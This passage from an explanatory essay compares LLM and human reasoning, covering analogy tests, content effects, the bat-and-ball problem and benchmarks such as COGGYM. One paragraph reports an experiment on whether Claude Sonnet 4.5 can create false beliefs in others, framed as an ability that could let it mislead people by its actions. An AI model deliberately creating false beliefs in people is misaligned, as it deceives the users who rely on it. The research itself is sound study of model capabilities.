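People can misuse this argument to excuse any failure. Taylor Webb and colleagues had found that GPT-3 could solve analogies such as "if ABC becomes ABD, what does IJK become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and LLMs did much worse, while people still did fairly well. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the LLMs had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the new version requires counting positions in the shuffled alphabet, which LLMs are bad at. That reply needs evidence, and it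 can be tested. If counting is the problem, an LLM's performance should recover when it can run a program to count, and Webb's group reported that GPT-4's did.

Whether a demand is irrelevant also depends on the claim. In Slater's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of creating a false belief were about an eighth of its odds of correctly answering questions about one. If it answered 90% of the questions correctly, for instance, it would succeed at only about 53% of the tasks. Having to plan several moves is a distraction when the claim is that Claude can follow what people believe, but planning is part of the ability when the claim is that it could mislead people by its actions.

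Millière and Rathkopf also criticise what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that an LLM lacks an ability if it doesn't use the human method. An LLM that has learned a general procedure for addition can add, even if no person has ever used that procedure. If it has only memorised a table of sums, it can't really add, because it will fail on sums outside the table. Their argument is right as long as it is only about what the LLM can do, not about how people add.

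### Results that last and results that don't

Findings about people can be a good guide to where LLMs will go wrong. For example, both people and LLMs tend to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable, which psychologists call a content effect. Many people accept the invalid argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers. In 2022 Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues used newly written problems to test LLMs for content effects. Like people, the LLMs were more accurate when the logical answer was also the believable one. They also did better on a well-known puzzle about testing a rule when the rule was realistic than when it was arbitrary.

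The effect may have a different cause in LLMs than in people. LLMs learn from text in which people assert believable things more often than unbelievable ones, and that could be enough to produce the effect.

Another human finding held for some LLMs but not for later ones. When told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people first think the ball costs 10 cents. The right answer is 5 cents. In 2023 Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Kosinski gave new problems of this type to a series of OpenAI's LLMs. The smallest often failed to give a sensible answer. Larger LLMs made the intuitive human error more often, up to the last version of GPT-3 before ChatGPT. ChatGPT reversed this trend and mostly answered correctly. It stayed accurate even when the researchers prevented it from writing out its reasoning, so the improvement didn't come only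 from doing so.

Newer versions of a model can be more human-like than older ones. Zhang and Ma tested their digital twins on 16 effects from research on judgment, most of them biases. Two versions of DeepSeek V3 reproduced seven of the effects, and the later V4-Flash reproduced 11. For example, people are reluctant to abandon something they have already paid for. V4-Flash showed the same reluctance, while the V3 versions showed the opposite tendency.

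LLMs from the same period can also differ from one another as much as from people. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026), 175 people and five LLMs chose which potions to learn to brew in a simple game. People explored gradually, each in their own way. Most of the LLMs either found one recipe and kept repeating it or learned surprisingly little. Each LLM had its own pattern, which varied little from run to run. Centaur, one of the five, didn't choose as people do either.

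Researchers who want to apply a result about GPT-4 to another LLM therefore have to extrapolate, as they would from a mouse to a rat, but they can usually test the other LLM at little cost. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, built a system for doing this with 258 experiments on everyday reasoning, and used it on 50 LLMs released between April 2024 and April 2026. Larger and newer LLMs gave more human-like answers on the whole, but the improvement was much slower than in mathematics or programming. On the text experiments, the best LLM's average answers explained 59% of the variation in people's average answers, whereas the average answers of one half of the human participants explained 93% of the variation in the other half's.
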